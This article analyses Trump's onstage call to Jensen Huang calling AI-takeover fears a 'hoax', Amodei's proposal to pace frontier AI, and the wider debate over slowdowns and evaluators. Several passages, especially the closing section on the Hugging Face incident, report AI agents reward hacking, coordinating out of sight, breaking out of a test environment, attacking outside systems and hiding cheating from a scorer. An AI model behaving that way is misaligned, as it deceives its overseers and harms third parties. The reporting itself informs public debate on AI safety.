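# Trump's phone call to Nvidia's Jensen Huang during the September 2026 dispute over slowing AI

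## The call of 14 September 2026 and the week before it

On 14 September 2026, US President Donald Trump phoned Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chip company Nvidia, while Huang was on stage at a technology conference in Los Angeles. Huang put the call on speaker, and Trump told him in front of an audience of thousands that AI would not be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax".

"The whole thing" was the fear of an AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that people cannot take back. People have argued about that possibility for decades, but now the heads of three companies working on frontier AI, the most capable AI models at a given time, were raising the alarm. Two days before the call, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, had published an essay asking his industry to slow down. Sam Altman of OpenAI, the maker of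 ChatGPT, and Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also builds AI models, backed him the same day. The president was telling them that they did not need to slow down.

Amodei wanted to slow the rate at which models gain capabilities, without halting training, so that safety work could keep up. He calls this "pacing the frontier". A pause goes further, halting the training of more capable models for a set time or until a condition is met. On the call, Trump spoke as if someone had proposed stopping the industry altogether. People who share his impatience often speak of "doomerism", a dismissive word for the view that AI may cause human extinction or loss of control.

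### Caller, guest and hosts

Nvidia designs the specialised chips that AI companies use in data centres to train and run their models. The rush to buy more of this computing power, which the industry calls compute, has helped make Nvidia the world's most valuable company. Bloomberg's report of the call, published in The Straits Times as *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang puts Trump on speakerphone while downplaying AI risks* (2026), describes Nvidia as the top beneficiary of the AI building boom and Trump as a fierce advocate of data centres in the face of growing opposition. The two men therefore had little to disagree about on data centres before the call.

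They also knew each other well. Trump has called Huang a "smart man", James recalls in *Trump Calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang Live Onstage* (2026), and Huang has called Trump America's "unique advantage". Huang used that phrase in July 2025 at another event held by the podcast that staged the Los Angeles conference. PC Gamer's *Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang calls Trump 'America's unique advantage'* reports that Trump was also scheduled to appear at that earlier event, which took place within a day of the White House publishing its AI action plan. Huang once persuaded Trump not to send National Guard troops to San Francisco, as Ramesh notes in *Nvidia CEO takes unexpected Trump call on stage to dismiss AI risks* (2026), and he sits on the president's science and technology advisory council.

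The conference was the All-In Summit, held from 13 to 15 September. David Sacks, Chamath Palihapitiya, Jason Calacanis and David Friedberg, the four investors who present the *All-In* podcast, host it. Until March 2026 Sacks was Trump's "AI and crypto czar", the White House's lead adviser on both subjects. He then became co-chair of the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, where Huang is also a member, so Trump was calling one of his advisers at a conference that another helps to run.

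### From Coxon's resignation to the fall in shares

The week's alarm started inside Anthropic, where the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned and posted a statement accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". By Wednesday 9 September, Axios was covering the warnings of Anthropic insiders. According to the Bloomberg report, Coxon directed the charge at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Murphy (2026), in *Sam Altman, Elon Musk Back Anthropic CEO's Call to Slow AI Development*, adds that he accused the industry's leaders of neglecting to develop their models responsibly. According to Kobie (2026), in *Trump says AI concerns a "hoax" in on stage call*, one of his colleagues then put the chance that AI will end humanity in the near future at more than 10 per cent.

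"Hoax" was partly a response to these two claims. Coxon complained that companies were gambling with other people's lives, and someone can share that complaint while expecting the gamble to succeed. A forecast of "more than 10 per cent" is also compatible with thinking survival much more likely. When Trump said the robots "will not be taking over", he was denying a flat prediction that neither claim depends on.

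Amodei published the 3,800-word *We Must Pace the Frontier* on Saturday 12 September. Its central demand is that AI companies "must slow the pace" at which they make their models more capable. Amodei also wanted outside assessors stationed permanently inside the companies. Murphy reports that Amodei had grown more concerned for two reasons. One was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do more and more of the work of building their successors, so that progress speeds up and may outrun the companies' ability to control the result. The other was a recent incident in which OpenAI's models, working together without human intervention, carried out unauthorized cyberattacks.

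Altman's endorsement came within hours, and Murphy's story, published at 12.47 that afternoon, already had both him and Musk in its headline. James remarks that Altman and Musk are rivals who rarely agree in public. Their agreement is therefore some evidence of real worry, though it does not rule out a shared commercial interest, which many people suspected. Kobie lists suspicions at the time that the alarm was meant to boost Anthropic before its planned stock market flotation, to let AI companies write their own rules, or to keep challengers such as China from catching up.

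On the phone two days later, Trump, like the sceptics Kobie describes, dismissed the alarm as a manoeuvre. But he thought talk of a slowdown might help China, while they thought it might hold China back.

Democrats wanted the House of Representatives to cut its recess short and pass AI safety legislation. Mike Johnson, the Republican Speaker, replied that industry figures should take the lead on safety, and said that Trump planned to call AI executives together. Ramesh reports that a source told NBC News such a meeting was being organised but had no date yet. Johnson's answer seems odd because three of the industry figures he wanted to take the lead had said over the weekend which direction they wanted to go.

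On Sunday, Trump scoffed at the idea of regulating AI. On Monday morning he went further in a series of posts that already contained the main message of his call to Huang. In the last post, about an hour before he phoned Huang, he called the fear that AI will go rogue and wipe out humanity a "HOAX" and promised that progress "will not be stopped" on his watch because the United States has to stay ahead of China. Around the same time, he described the concerns as part of a "sick conspiracy".

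Investors took the weekend's essay seriously. American technology shares slumped on Monday 14 September, the day Huang took the stage, and Nvidia's fell 3.4 per cent. Bloomberg attributed the slump to concern that spending on AI might slow. If companies train new models more slowly, they may need fewer new chips and data centres, and the suppliers of both would sell less.

### The call in order

Stanciuc (2026) writes in *Trump phoned Jensen Huang onstage at the All-In Summit* that Huang was midway through an interview on Monday morning when the call came. In *Трамп особисто зателефонував голові Nvidia*, a Ukrainian account that links to TechCrunch's story and uses its photograph, Сизов (2026) writes that someone handed Huang a folding phone to answer it. Huang spoke with the phone at his ear for about a minute, so the crowd could not hear the president, then fumbled with the speaker setting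 for a few seconds. Kobie quotes him telling Trump that he was "speaking with the world".

Trump opened by joking that Huang could develop the most complex computer chip in the world but "can't figure out how to ...". The audience laughed.

Then he turned to AI. In James's version, which is the fullest, he said, "I know all about AI. I also have common sense about AI." He said that neither the robots nor the AI would be taking over and that "the whole thing is a hoax", but immediately added, "With that, we have to be a little bit careful." He said they had to do things "prudently", "but that doesn't mean we're going to stop an industry".

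These sentences are hard to reconcile, because if the whole thing is a hoax, there is nothing to be careful about. Trump may have meant that a takeover is a fantasy but that other dangers of AI, such as fraud or cyberattacks, are real and call for ordinary care. That position would be coherent, and many people hold it, but he named no danger, so the remark commits him to very little. In his last clause, he also rejects something Amodei had not asked for. An industry that slows the growth of its models' capabilities still trains and sells models.

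Trump then said the pushback against AI was "just playing right into the hands" of a lot of people who "don't want to see it happen". He said these might be "political people" or China. Huang replied, "We're not going to let that happen, sir."

Huang also said Trump had seen through the complexities of the issue. Trump said he believed Huang shared his view of AI development, and Huang agreed. 新浪网's *全场爆笑！特朗普电话中自称遗传基因好，黄仁勋秒接话：难怪懂AI* (2026), the Chinese portal Sina's repost of a report from the news outlet The Paper, describes Huang thanking the president for joining in to rebut the panic over AI. "I'm telling you, it's all a hoax," Trump replied, using the word for the second time. He then turned to data centres, which he said were great and made people and states wealthy, and criticised states that refuse permits for new ones. He called AI "the oil of the next 20, 25 years" and "bigger than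 the internet".

The word "hoax" came up twice, first after a denial that AI would take over and then immediately before a case for building data centres. The fear of an AI takeover and local resistance to data centres are separate disputes, though a listener could easily take them for one movement with one answer. A county can object to a data centre's power demand or noise without holding any opinion about superintelligence, and Amodei had asked for slower gains in capability, not for states to refuse building permits.

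Toward the end of the call, Trump brought up his uncle John Trump, who taught at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and was, the president said, "probably the best" professor it ever had. Trump said the family connection gave him a genetic advantage in understanding technology. "That explains why you know so much about AI," Huang replied. The exchange amused people well outside the hall. Sina's headline was about the genes and Huang's quick reply, and did not mention the hoax.

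Huang said two other things during the call, though it is less clear when. He promised Trump that "everybody wins" in America's AI race, meaning every industry, every company and every state. He also told Trump that thousands of people were clapping.

### What different outlets made of it

The public record of the call is video. Ben Pouladian, a technology entrepreneur in the audience, and other attendees posted clips on X, and the podcast has its own footage. Reporters who worked from this material agree on the main lines but differ in what they chose to print. The differences in how they worded the quotations are much smaller and mostly trivial. Stanciuc has "put you on speaker" where James has "put me on speaker". *Trump and Jensen Huang unite against AI doomers in surprise on-stage call* (Scribner, 2026) includes the statement that the AI will not be taking over "the rest of the world",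 a phrase that James leaves out.

| Account | How it frames the call | Detail it supplies |
|---|---|---|
| Scribner (Axios) | Trump and Huang united against "AI doomers" | Huang's "everybody wins" reply |
| The Straits Times (Bloomberg) | Trump dismissing AI's dangers, Huang agreeing | "Don't want to see it happen"; the criticism of states over permits |
| Compton (Fox Business) | The president pushing back as executives urge safeguards | The clash in Silicon Valley over slowing down |
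| James (Mediaite) | Another declaration that Trump will not regulate AI | The minute at Huang's ear; "prudently"; the uncle at MIT |
| Stanciuc (The Next Web) | A joint rejection of the industry's main argument that week | "We're not going to let that happen, sir" |
| Сизов (InternetUA) | Huang's phone and jacket, then the talk of a hoax | The phone someone handed him; the line about applause |

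The Fox Business story, *Trump calls Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang during summit, dismisses AI fears* (Compton, 2026), and the Axios story both lead with the dismissal, as nearly all the coverage did, because it was the news. But neither Scribner nor the Bloomberg report prints Trump's sentence about being careful, so someone who read only those two would think his position was simpler than the one he stated. The omission should not be given too much weight, because Trump gave caution only two short clauses and spent the rest of the call dismissing the worry.

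Huang was more guarded when he was not on the phone with Trump. Elsewhere in his appearance, he praised Coxon's courage and said that companies that feel out of control should pause or pace themselves. Scribner and Stanciuc both report these remarks alongside his agreement with Trump, but most headlines included only the agreement.

### What Huang said he would not let happen

One of Huang's sentences drew more interpretation than the rest. TechCrunch's headline had him telling Trump that "we" would not let an AI slowdown happen. Multiplayer.it's *Trump telefona a Jensen Huang durante la conferenza* (2026) likewise presented the sentence as his answer to a question about slowing AI development. Huang said "that", not "slowdown", so his meaning depends on what came just before.

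In Stanciuc's account, Huang's reply comes directly after Trump's remark about political people and China. It then most naturally refers to what Trump had just warned of, America's opponents getting what they want. Huang would be saying that "we" will not help those opponents, an easy assurance that any chief executive might give any president.

The exact wording of Trump's warning complicates this a little. Stanciuc and James both paraphrase him as saying that the opponents do not want America to succeed or to prosper. The Bloomberg report quotes him directly as saying that they "don't want to see it happen", where "it" is presumably the growth of AI in America. Huang's "let that happen" repeats Trump's verb, but his "that" cannot mean the same thing as Trump's "it", because he would then have been promising to prevent the boom they were both celebrating. "That" must refer to the opponents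 getting their way, which on Trump's telling would mean AI not happening, or happening more slowly.

TechCrunch's headline attributes opposition to a slowdown to Huang, but that reading depends on Trump's premise that a slowdown serves America's opponents. If one accepts the premise, denying those opponents a victory means refusing a slowdown. Someone who rejects it could want to deny China any advantage and, for that very reason, want American companies to keep better control of their models.

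The headline still has some basis. The slowdown was the main subject of discussion that week, the market was falling because of it, and at least one person in the hall, Pouladian, heard the call as a reply to Amodei. His caption to his clip said that America would not lose the AI race and that "whatever Dario said this weekend" would not stop its progress. He combined the two readings with no sign of noticing a difference, and most of the audience may well have done the same.

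Huang's remarks about companies that feel out of control count against reading his words as a vow to prevent any AI slowdown. He would have contradicted himself by telling those companies to pause or pace their work, unless he meant that a single firm may slow down but the industry as a whole may not, which is possible. Who "we" refers to is also unclear. Nvidia sells chips and does not decide how fast Anthropic or OpenAI trains its next model, and Huang did not explain on the phone how he would stop them from slowing down if they chose to. The quotation "we're not going to let an AI slowdown happen" goes further than he did. The fairest reading is that he promised Trump that America's rivals would not win, and left the president and the crowd to infer the rest.

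### Whether the call was planned

Scribner and Compton both use the word "surprise" in describing the call, and Ramesh writes of an unexpected interruption. Reporters could see that the audience was surprised, but not whether Huang, his hosts or Nvidia's staff expected the call. Scribner and Ramesh quote nobody from the White House, Nvidia or the podcast on this point. Scribner is also cautious about whether the call took place, writing that Huang "appeared to receive" a call from the president.

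Some details look unrehearsed. A producer who had planned the call would probably have let the crowd hear the first minute and shown Huang how to work the speaker. Huang's remark that Trump was speaking with the world sounds like a warning to a caller who might not have known that others were listening, but it would also suit a planned performance, so it is weak evidence.

Other details suggest that someone knew what was coming. If Сизов is right that Huang was handed the phone, a person off stage had it first and judged the call worth interrupting an interview for, though that person may only have seen the president's name on the screen. The hour was also unusual. In October 2025 Huang told reporters that all of Trump's calls to him came at "10:30 at night", Washington time, according to Axios' *Trump looms large over Nvidia conference* (2025), and in June 2026 Fortune was still writing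 about midnight calls between the two. This call came on a Monday morning in Los Angeles, during a public interview, about an hour after Trump had posted the same message in capital letters.

The break from habit would make sense if Trump knew Huang was on stage and wanted the audience. It would also make sense if he had spent the morning posting about AI, was still worked up about it, and called the friendliest person in the business. The first explanation seems somewhat more likely, given the timing and the fact that Sacks's podcast was running the event. Only one person would have needed to tell Trump where Huang was that morning. This explanation also fits with Huang being unprepared for the call and fumbling with the speaker while several thousand people waited.

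## What "slowing down" AI would mean, and who should decide it

In the week of the call, people used the word "slowdown" for four things. A company can halt training for a time, so that it builds nothing more capable than what it already has. It can keep training but increase its models' capabilities more slowly. It can finish a model on schedule and delay the release. A government can also set a legal limit for the whole industry.

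A legal limit differs from the other meanings of "slowing down" because a law could impose a halt, a slower rate or a delay. People who agree that models are improving too fast can still disagree about who should act on it.

A halt to training can be almost invisible to customers, as OpenAI had shown a month earlier. On 18 August 2026, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the models it was preparing to deploy. (Reinforcement learning is the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and is rewarded for good results.) Its largest planned run was still on hold, while smaller runs and evaluations continued, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *OpenAI pauses major AI training run over cyber risks*. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to a July incident in which its models broke into the AI platform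 Hugging Face, and to early signs that a coming model, Astra, might cross OpenAI's "critical" threshold for hacking ability. Time magazine's headline was *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026). But Altman said that a new model was still due soon and that the pause would affect later ones, according to *"急踩刹车"，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周* (刘, 2026), published by the Chinese business news service Yicai. GPT-6 Astra reached customers in early September.

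When a company delays a release, the public waits, but staff can still use the company's strongest model to help build the next one. A delay therefore does very little to address concerns about what happens inside the labs.

How fast capabilities grow is the hardest of these for an outsider to observe. Launch dates are public, and a company can announce that it has stopped training. But finding out whether models are improving more slowly than they otherwise would have requires measuring unreleased models over months, with the company's cooperation.

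### Where the speakers stood

On the phone, Trump ruled out stopping "an industry", which hardly anyone in the dispute had asked for. Amodei writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". Altman's endorsement adopted Amodei's term and promised that OpenAI would also take in independent evaluators; Wheatley prints it in full in *Sam Altman and Elon Musk back Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (2026). Musk wrote "Dario is right", which doesn't commit SpaceX to anything specific. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) reports that Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, said the essay pointed towards the right path. It also reports that Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, told staff in a memo that companies must take time to make the technology safe, and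 supported more testing by third parties.

Marc Benioff, the chief executive of Salesforce, interviewed Altman, Amodei and Huang the day after the call at Dreamforce, the software company's annual San Francisco conference. Huang accepted delaying a single product if its maker doubts its safety, but he opposed a general slowdown and new laws. Benioff said afterwards that the labs can set their own pace and must be accountable (Stanciuc, *"We don't need any new laws," Jensen Huang tells Dreamforce*, 2026). He also told a local television station that "we already have regulations around the models" (ABC7 San Francisco, *AI leaders call for safety while debating government regulation at Dreamforce*, 2026). David Sacks, the *All-In* host and former White House adviser, similarly said that the labs are free to slow down if they want to.

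Altman came closest among the executives to endorsing a halt. He said companies should be ready to slow down or even stop if they reached a point where they could not go on safely, according to *Altman：AI行业能够应对安全风险，媒体报道方式令人失望*, 赵's report for the Chinese financial site Wallstreetcn. He also said he was "very confident" the industry could avoid reaching that point.

### Amodei's two reasons

Amodei took the phrase "pacing the frontier" from an open letter of late July. Mowshowitz, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, reports that 1,224 employees of frontier AI companies had signed it and that OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed it. In the passage Reece (2026) quotes, the letter said cautiously that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks. By September, Amodei thought it was time to use that option, and he says two things convinced him.

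One was the speed of AI progress. He writes that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since roughly the summer, mainly through recursive self-improvement. He thinks companies should pursue recursive self-improvement "very carefully, if at all".

His other reason was the Hugging Face incident, which involved AI agents, models that use tools to carry out multi-step tasks with little human direction. Amodei describes a swarm of agents that attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the group and tried to hack the "grader" that scored their work. He grants that nobody was hurt and that the damage was small. But he fears that within 6 to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm (one pursuing aims its developers did not intend) could take over the whole internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and do hundreds of billions of dollars of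 damage.

The argument depends on both reasons, because a system poses this kind of danger only if it is both very capable and badly misaligned. By Amodei's account, capability was already rising fast, while misalignment falls only when researchers find out how to reduce it. If that research cannot go much faster, the remaining way to prevent the danger is to let capability rise more slowly. A critic could reject the argument by denying the acceleration, treating the incident as one company's blunder, or holding that safety work can keep up at the present speed. Amodei replies only to the second objection. He says that similar but milder incidents had happened across the industry, including at Anthropic, and that every frontier company should act as if this one had happened to it.

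### Why now and not in 2023

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from technology, published an open letter asking for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful models. Amodei thinks the idea made little sense then, because nobody could say what they would do with the extra time. Models at the time could not act coherently in the world or carry out serious deception, cheating or cyberattacks, so studying them to understand the dangers of AI would have been like studying human psychology through experiments on bacteria.

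The models of 2026 misbehave in these ways, which makes them, in his words, "an almost endless gold mine of insight". He believes a slowdown could greatly reduce the risk of something going seriously wrong if it delayed critical levels of capability by even a year or two and researchers used that time to improve alignment. Society would also have more time to decide how it wants people to use the technology.

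This explains why time is more useful now than it was in 2023, but it does not show that pacing is better than a pause. If today's models offer so much to study, researchers could keep studying them while training was paused. The research argument for pacing is that some failures may appear only in somewhat stronger models, just as swarms of agents attacking strangers did not appear in the models of 2023, so someone has to build those stronger models, slowly, to study them.

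In a follow-up essay in November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". His main reasons are that authoritarian states must not build AI first, that its benefits are great, and that he believes people can build it safely. He adds that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise.

If a dangerous level of capability is 6 to 12 months away at the current speed, as Amodei fears for the botnet, companies would have to slow to between a third and a half of that speed to delay it by one year, and to between a fifth and a third to delay it by two. The levels he calls critical may be further away than the botnet, in which case a smaller slowdown would achieve the same delay. On his own timetable, though, "pacing" could easily mean giving up more than half the rate of progress, which is more than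 the word suggests. His promise that progress "will still seem fast" is believable mainly because progress had sped up so much.

OpenAI's work in August suggests how a company might use the time. It divided the work into monitoring, which catches suspicious behaviour; alignment, which makes harmful behaviour less likely; and security, which limits what a model can reach. Its new monitoring system was meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes of spotting something suspicious. 刘 writes that the company estimated the system's computing use at about 20 per cent of that of the activity it was watching. Safety work therefore competes with training for compute as well as time, and a company that slows down without moving compute to safety work may achieve less than Amodei hopes.

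### The three steps

Amodei's plan begins with embedded evaluators, outside assessors with employee-like access inside an AI company. They would check whether the company keeps to its safety practices and commitments, report incidents, and help assess the alignment of training processes as well as finished models. He cites the precedent of banking, where supervisors from the regulator sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. Anthropic immediately committed to using such evaluators, and Amodei called on governments to require them at the other frontier companies.

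Next, companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked" progress. The word "unchecked" may leave room for a company with good checks to move faster. Some of these agreements could break antitrust law, which restricts deals between competitors, so they would need the government's support.

Finally, the United States and other democracies would try to coordinate with authoritarian governments, mainly China's, as far as they can verify that the other side is complying. Amodei says the steps need not come strictly in this order and that some may be much harder than others.

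On 12 September, Anthropic bound itself to inspection by evaluators, the only measure within its own power. Evaluators let other people check whether a company that has promised to slow down is doing so, but they do not slow anything down themselves. The slowing depended on rivals and governments.

Amodei described the sequence more plainly at Dreamforce, using carmakers as an example. If another carmaker has a safety incident, perhaps with its brakes, and your company believes it has the best record, he said it should first look at its own record, since "I'm sure we're not perfect", and only then "organize the rest of the industry" around standards.

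*How to pace the US frontier*, from AI Futures, which publishes scenarios about advanced AI, defines pacing as legally controlling when anyone in a given jurisdiction may develop AI above a specified level of capability. Unlike an agreement between companies, such a control would bind companies whose chief executives had not agreed to it. The group's earlier scenario, *AI 2040: Plan A*, put international coordination before serious domestic regulation, but the group now says it may be good to start domestically and expand from there.

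### Whether the labs need anyone's permission

Sacks's objection is fair. No law required Anthropic or OpenAI to train its next model that month. If their chief executives believed the pace was dangerous, they could slow down without waiting for a regulator. Anthropic had announced evaluators instead of slowing down.

The usual reply is that a company acting alone loses ground and changes little else. Anthropic had made this reply itself. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Downes, 2026) repeats the company's statement, quoted by the journalist Jason Hiner, that a pause by a single lab "would change who the front-runner is" but would not create the wider deliberation that was missing. Downes, who writes about learning technology, is sceptical because he doubts that Amodei's measures address the danger Amodei describes.

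The reply is good only if companies would behave differently once they could coordinate, which depends on what they want. If each would gladly slow down as long as it knew the others were doing the same, the problem is a lack of trust, and inspectors who can vouch for everyone may be enough to solve it. If each would rather keep racing while its rivals slowed, inspectors would catch the cheating but could not stop it, so cheating would need a penalty, which in practice means a law. Altman and Musk agreed with Amodei within hours, which suggests a lack of trust more than a wish to cheat, but this is weak evidence because a post on X doesn't commit them to anything.

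OpenAI's August pause is better evidence, and it partly supports Sacks, because it shows that a company under commercial pressure can slow down without waiting for its rivals. OpenAI slowed part of its training on its own, even though its second-quarter revenue was $6.7 billion, against more than $11.5 billion at Anthropic, and its operating loss had widened to $12.3 billion. But the pause was only partial, and some of the work resumed after two weeks.

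It also drew suspicion. Some commenters whom 刘 cites wondered whether "safety" would become the standard excuse for a training run that had gone badly, since outsiders can hardly tell the difference. Michael Burry, the investor known from *The Big Short*, similarly thought the September appeal could hide growth that was already slowing. An evaluator inside the company could settle such questions, which is a reason to want evaluators even if companies are free to slow down on their own.

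OpenAI may have gone further within a week of the call. SnipVote's *OpenAI pauses training of its 'most capable models'* (2026), a machine-written summary of a story in The Verge, reports that the company halted training, evaluation and tool use on its top models from 20 September, after a model escaped its test environment and reached the internet. The summary is weak evidence for the details, but if it is roughly right, OpenAI stopped more of its work after Trump promised that progress would not stop than it had before.

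### Altman on waiting for rivals

At Dreamforce, Altman raised his own objection to the reply about rivals, saying that no company should make its safety depend on what its competitors do (Constantin, 2026, *"The world is right to be afraid," Sam Altman says*). *三位AI巨头CEO同台辩论* (虎嗅网, 2026), an account on a Chinese technology site, reports that he called it dangerous to say that one will slow down only if rivals do. It presents this as an attack on Amodei, whom Altman had endorsed three days earlier.

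That account overstates the contradiction. A company can commit to a minimum safety standard whatever its rivals do, and also want an agreement that slows everyone more than that standard requires. Amodei had asked for both, and he did not make his evaluators conditional on what rivals did.

Amodei still faces a difficulty. If Anthropic's current pace is safe enough for Anthropic, it is less clear why the company "must" slow down, and if it is not, Anthropic should slow down now under Altman's rule. Amodei responds by treating the danger as industry-wide. If Anthropic drops back, the danger from its own models falls, but a less careful company may take the lead, and the total danger may not fall at all. This position is coherent, but every other company in the race could also adopt it, including those that wrongly believe they are the careful one.

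Altman did not ask for regulation. 赵 reports that he said AI companies can improve their models safely without outside compulsion. He compared the industry to aviation, which he said had become so safe through a culture of reporting accidents, accumulated experience and oversight by federal agencies. He did not conclude that AI needs similar oversight. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had meanwhile been talking privately for weeks and had begun to discuss a permanent safety body for the industry.

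### Karpf's objection

An industry safety body is the kind of thing Dave Karpf, who studies politics and technology at George Washington University, warned against that week. "It is a mistake to let the AI industry shape" its own regulation, he argues in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), even if its leaders mean well. He thinks Amodei does mean well. But Anthropic was winning the race, telling investors about a $30 trillion market and preparing to sell shares to the public, and Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026), a short newsletter summary of the argument, he grants Amodei's plans "the vague shape of a good idea" but thinks they do not hold up when examined closely.

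The share sale is weaker evidence than Karpf makes it out to be, because a company can go public and still train its models more slowly. But going public brings in shareholders who will want growth, so the company will find it harder to keep a promise to slow down.

He is more persuasive about the evaluators. He points out that the government places supervisors inside banks, and that banks listen to them because large fines may follow. He then asks who would pay Amodei's evaluators. Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. Evaluators who earned that much from funders deeply invested in Anthropic would hardly be independent, while evaluators who earned a fifth as much as equally skilled employees at the next desk would sooner or later apply for a job there. Karpf expects the result to look like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that audited Enron until the energy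 company collapsed in a fraud scandal.

But the law required Enron, as a listed company, to have an audit, and Andersen still failed while earning large consulting fees from it. The case supports Karpf's point about money better than his point about legal force. A law that required every AI company to admit evaluators, but let each company choose and pay its own, could fail in the same way.

He also cites the writer SE Gyges on METR, the nonprofit that Amodei names as a suitable evaluator. Gyges argues that METR has too few staff, is not truly independent and "has no authority over Anthropic that cannot be revoked at Anthropic's discretion". The complaint about authority is hard to answer while the arrangement is voluntary. But there is some evidence that METR is independent. In August it published its own investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and Amodei links to that investigation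 in his alarming description of the swarm. METR thus helped make an AI company's worst accident public without having any legal powers. However, Anthropic had not yet embedded anyone at that point, and Karpf's argument is about what happens to evaluators once they work inside a company.

### The evaluators arrive

Anthropic has since begun working with embedded evaluators, as Amodei reported in November. Altman had promised in September that OpenAI would do the same. Amodei adds that the White House Accord on Super Intelligence called for similar steps across the industry.

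Karpf predicted that such evaluators would have no real power. As long as they lack legal authority, their main leverage is publicity, so their influence depends heavily on what a company lets them publish.

If a company may redact evaluators' reports, readers will usually see that something is missing. A right to delay publication could do more harm when a report concerns a model about to launch, because the launch decision will have been made by the time anyone reads it. Even if the company could only ask for a delay, evaluators who want to keep their access would have a reason to agree.

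By November, Amodei was calling in a second essay for legislation that would require risk assessments, testing and auditing, and embedded evaluators, set speed limits to prevent "full recursive self-improvement", and pace frontier AI development. He describes Anthropic's voluntary measures as first steps towards such a framework. Huang and Sacks had rejected an industry-wide legal limit in September, and Amodei's first essay had sought to limit speed mainly through coordination among companies with government support.

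He also wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, and he says companies that obey it should still be open to lawsuits for harm they cause through carelessness. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) strongly agrees with both.

The new proposal includes the legal force Karpf said was missing, but the head of an AI company is still drafting the rules, which was his other complaint. Mowshowitz worries instead that the standard Anthropic sets for its rivals is itself "woefully inadequate". Amodei's strategy is to stay near the front of AI development so that other companies copy Anthropic's safety practices, and he admits that being ahead also speeds up the field.

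## Whether the fear of an AI takeover is a hoax

A hoax is a story that someone makes up, knowing it is false, to deceive other people. Piltdown Man, the supposed missing link between apes and humans that Charles Dawson presented to London's geologists in 1912, was a hoax because somebody had filed down an orangutan's teeth and planted the jaw with pieces of a human skull.

People often use "hoax" more loosely, for alarms that are sincere but false. In 1976 American health officials sincerely expected a swine flu epidemic and vaccinated more than 40 million people, but it never came. People also use the word when someone exaggerates a real risk for gain. A firm that sells burglar alarms, for example, might exaggerate the number of burglaries. Its customers may overpay, but burglaries do happen and it still makes sense to have a lock.

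Trump's claim to Huang that "the whole thing is a hoax" implies that AI will not take over, that the people who warn of a takeover know this, and that they warn of it anyway for political or commercial gain. If AI will not take over but Amodei and the others honestly think it might, they have raised a false alarm. If the danger is real but smaller than they say, they are exaggerating. Either would be a serious criticism, but neither would make the fear a hoax.

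Trump was inconsistent about who was deceiving whom. He said the pushback against AI was "playing right into the hands" of political people or China, and someone who plays into another person's hands usually does so without meaning to. On that reading, Amodei and Altman are dupes, and the deceivers are the president's political opponents or a foreign government. He offered no evidence that either had invented the fear, which is older than the AI industry. In a 1951 lecture, the mathematician Alan Turing said that we should at some stage "expect the machines to take control". The fear could still be wrong, and people could still exploit it, but it was not invented for the 2026 dispute.

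### What OpenAI's agents did in July

The September warnings relied heavily on an incident in July 2026, when OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack and the agents broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets for developers. OpenAI published a 37-page account on 26 August. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, and Redwood Research, another safety research group, published a 91-page analysis the same day. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) covers both sets of findings.

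METR and Redwood identified 1,200 agents that had communicated on an unauthorised message board, sending about 70,000 messages. About 700 of the agents later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) contrasts that number with the "one or two" agents in earlier accounts.

The agents were trying to pass a test. Some of its problems were so hard that the experts who built it suspected they had no solution. OpenAI reported that its models came to the same conclusion, and that this seems to have led them to cheat. About 93 per cent of the tasks mentioned on the message board were among the hardest 22 per cent.

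METR and Redwood found that the agents broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it. Within hours of finding each other, the agents knew how to produce answers without solving the problems as intended. They spent nearly all their remaining effort trying to make those answers look honestly obtained to the scorer, and they also concealed behaviour that it might flag as cheating. Early reports, including one by The Decoder, had described the break-in as an attempt to steal the answers.

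Researchers call this reward hacking. A model trained to maximise a score finds a way to get that score that its developers never intended. OpenAI says it has patched the vast majority of the reward hacks it has seen, but that some still slip through, especially as tasks become more complex and models more capable.

OpenAI was also slow to notice. The core of the attack began on 8 July and peaked between 11 and 13 July. Hugging Face disclosed the breach on 16 July, and the next day OpenAI contacted it as a worried customer to ask whether the intruders had affected OpenAI's own data. An internal alert went off on 19 July, and on 20 July, 12 days after the core of the attack began, OpenAI found evidence that the intruders were its own agents.

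This is good evidence that current models can work together against their developers' intentions, attack strangers and hide what they are doing, all for a test score, but it is not evidence that they seek power. The agents did not gain lasting control of anything, and even Amodei calls the economic damage minimal.

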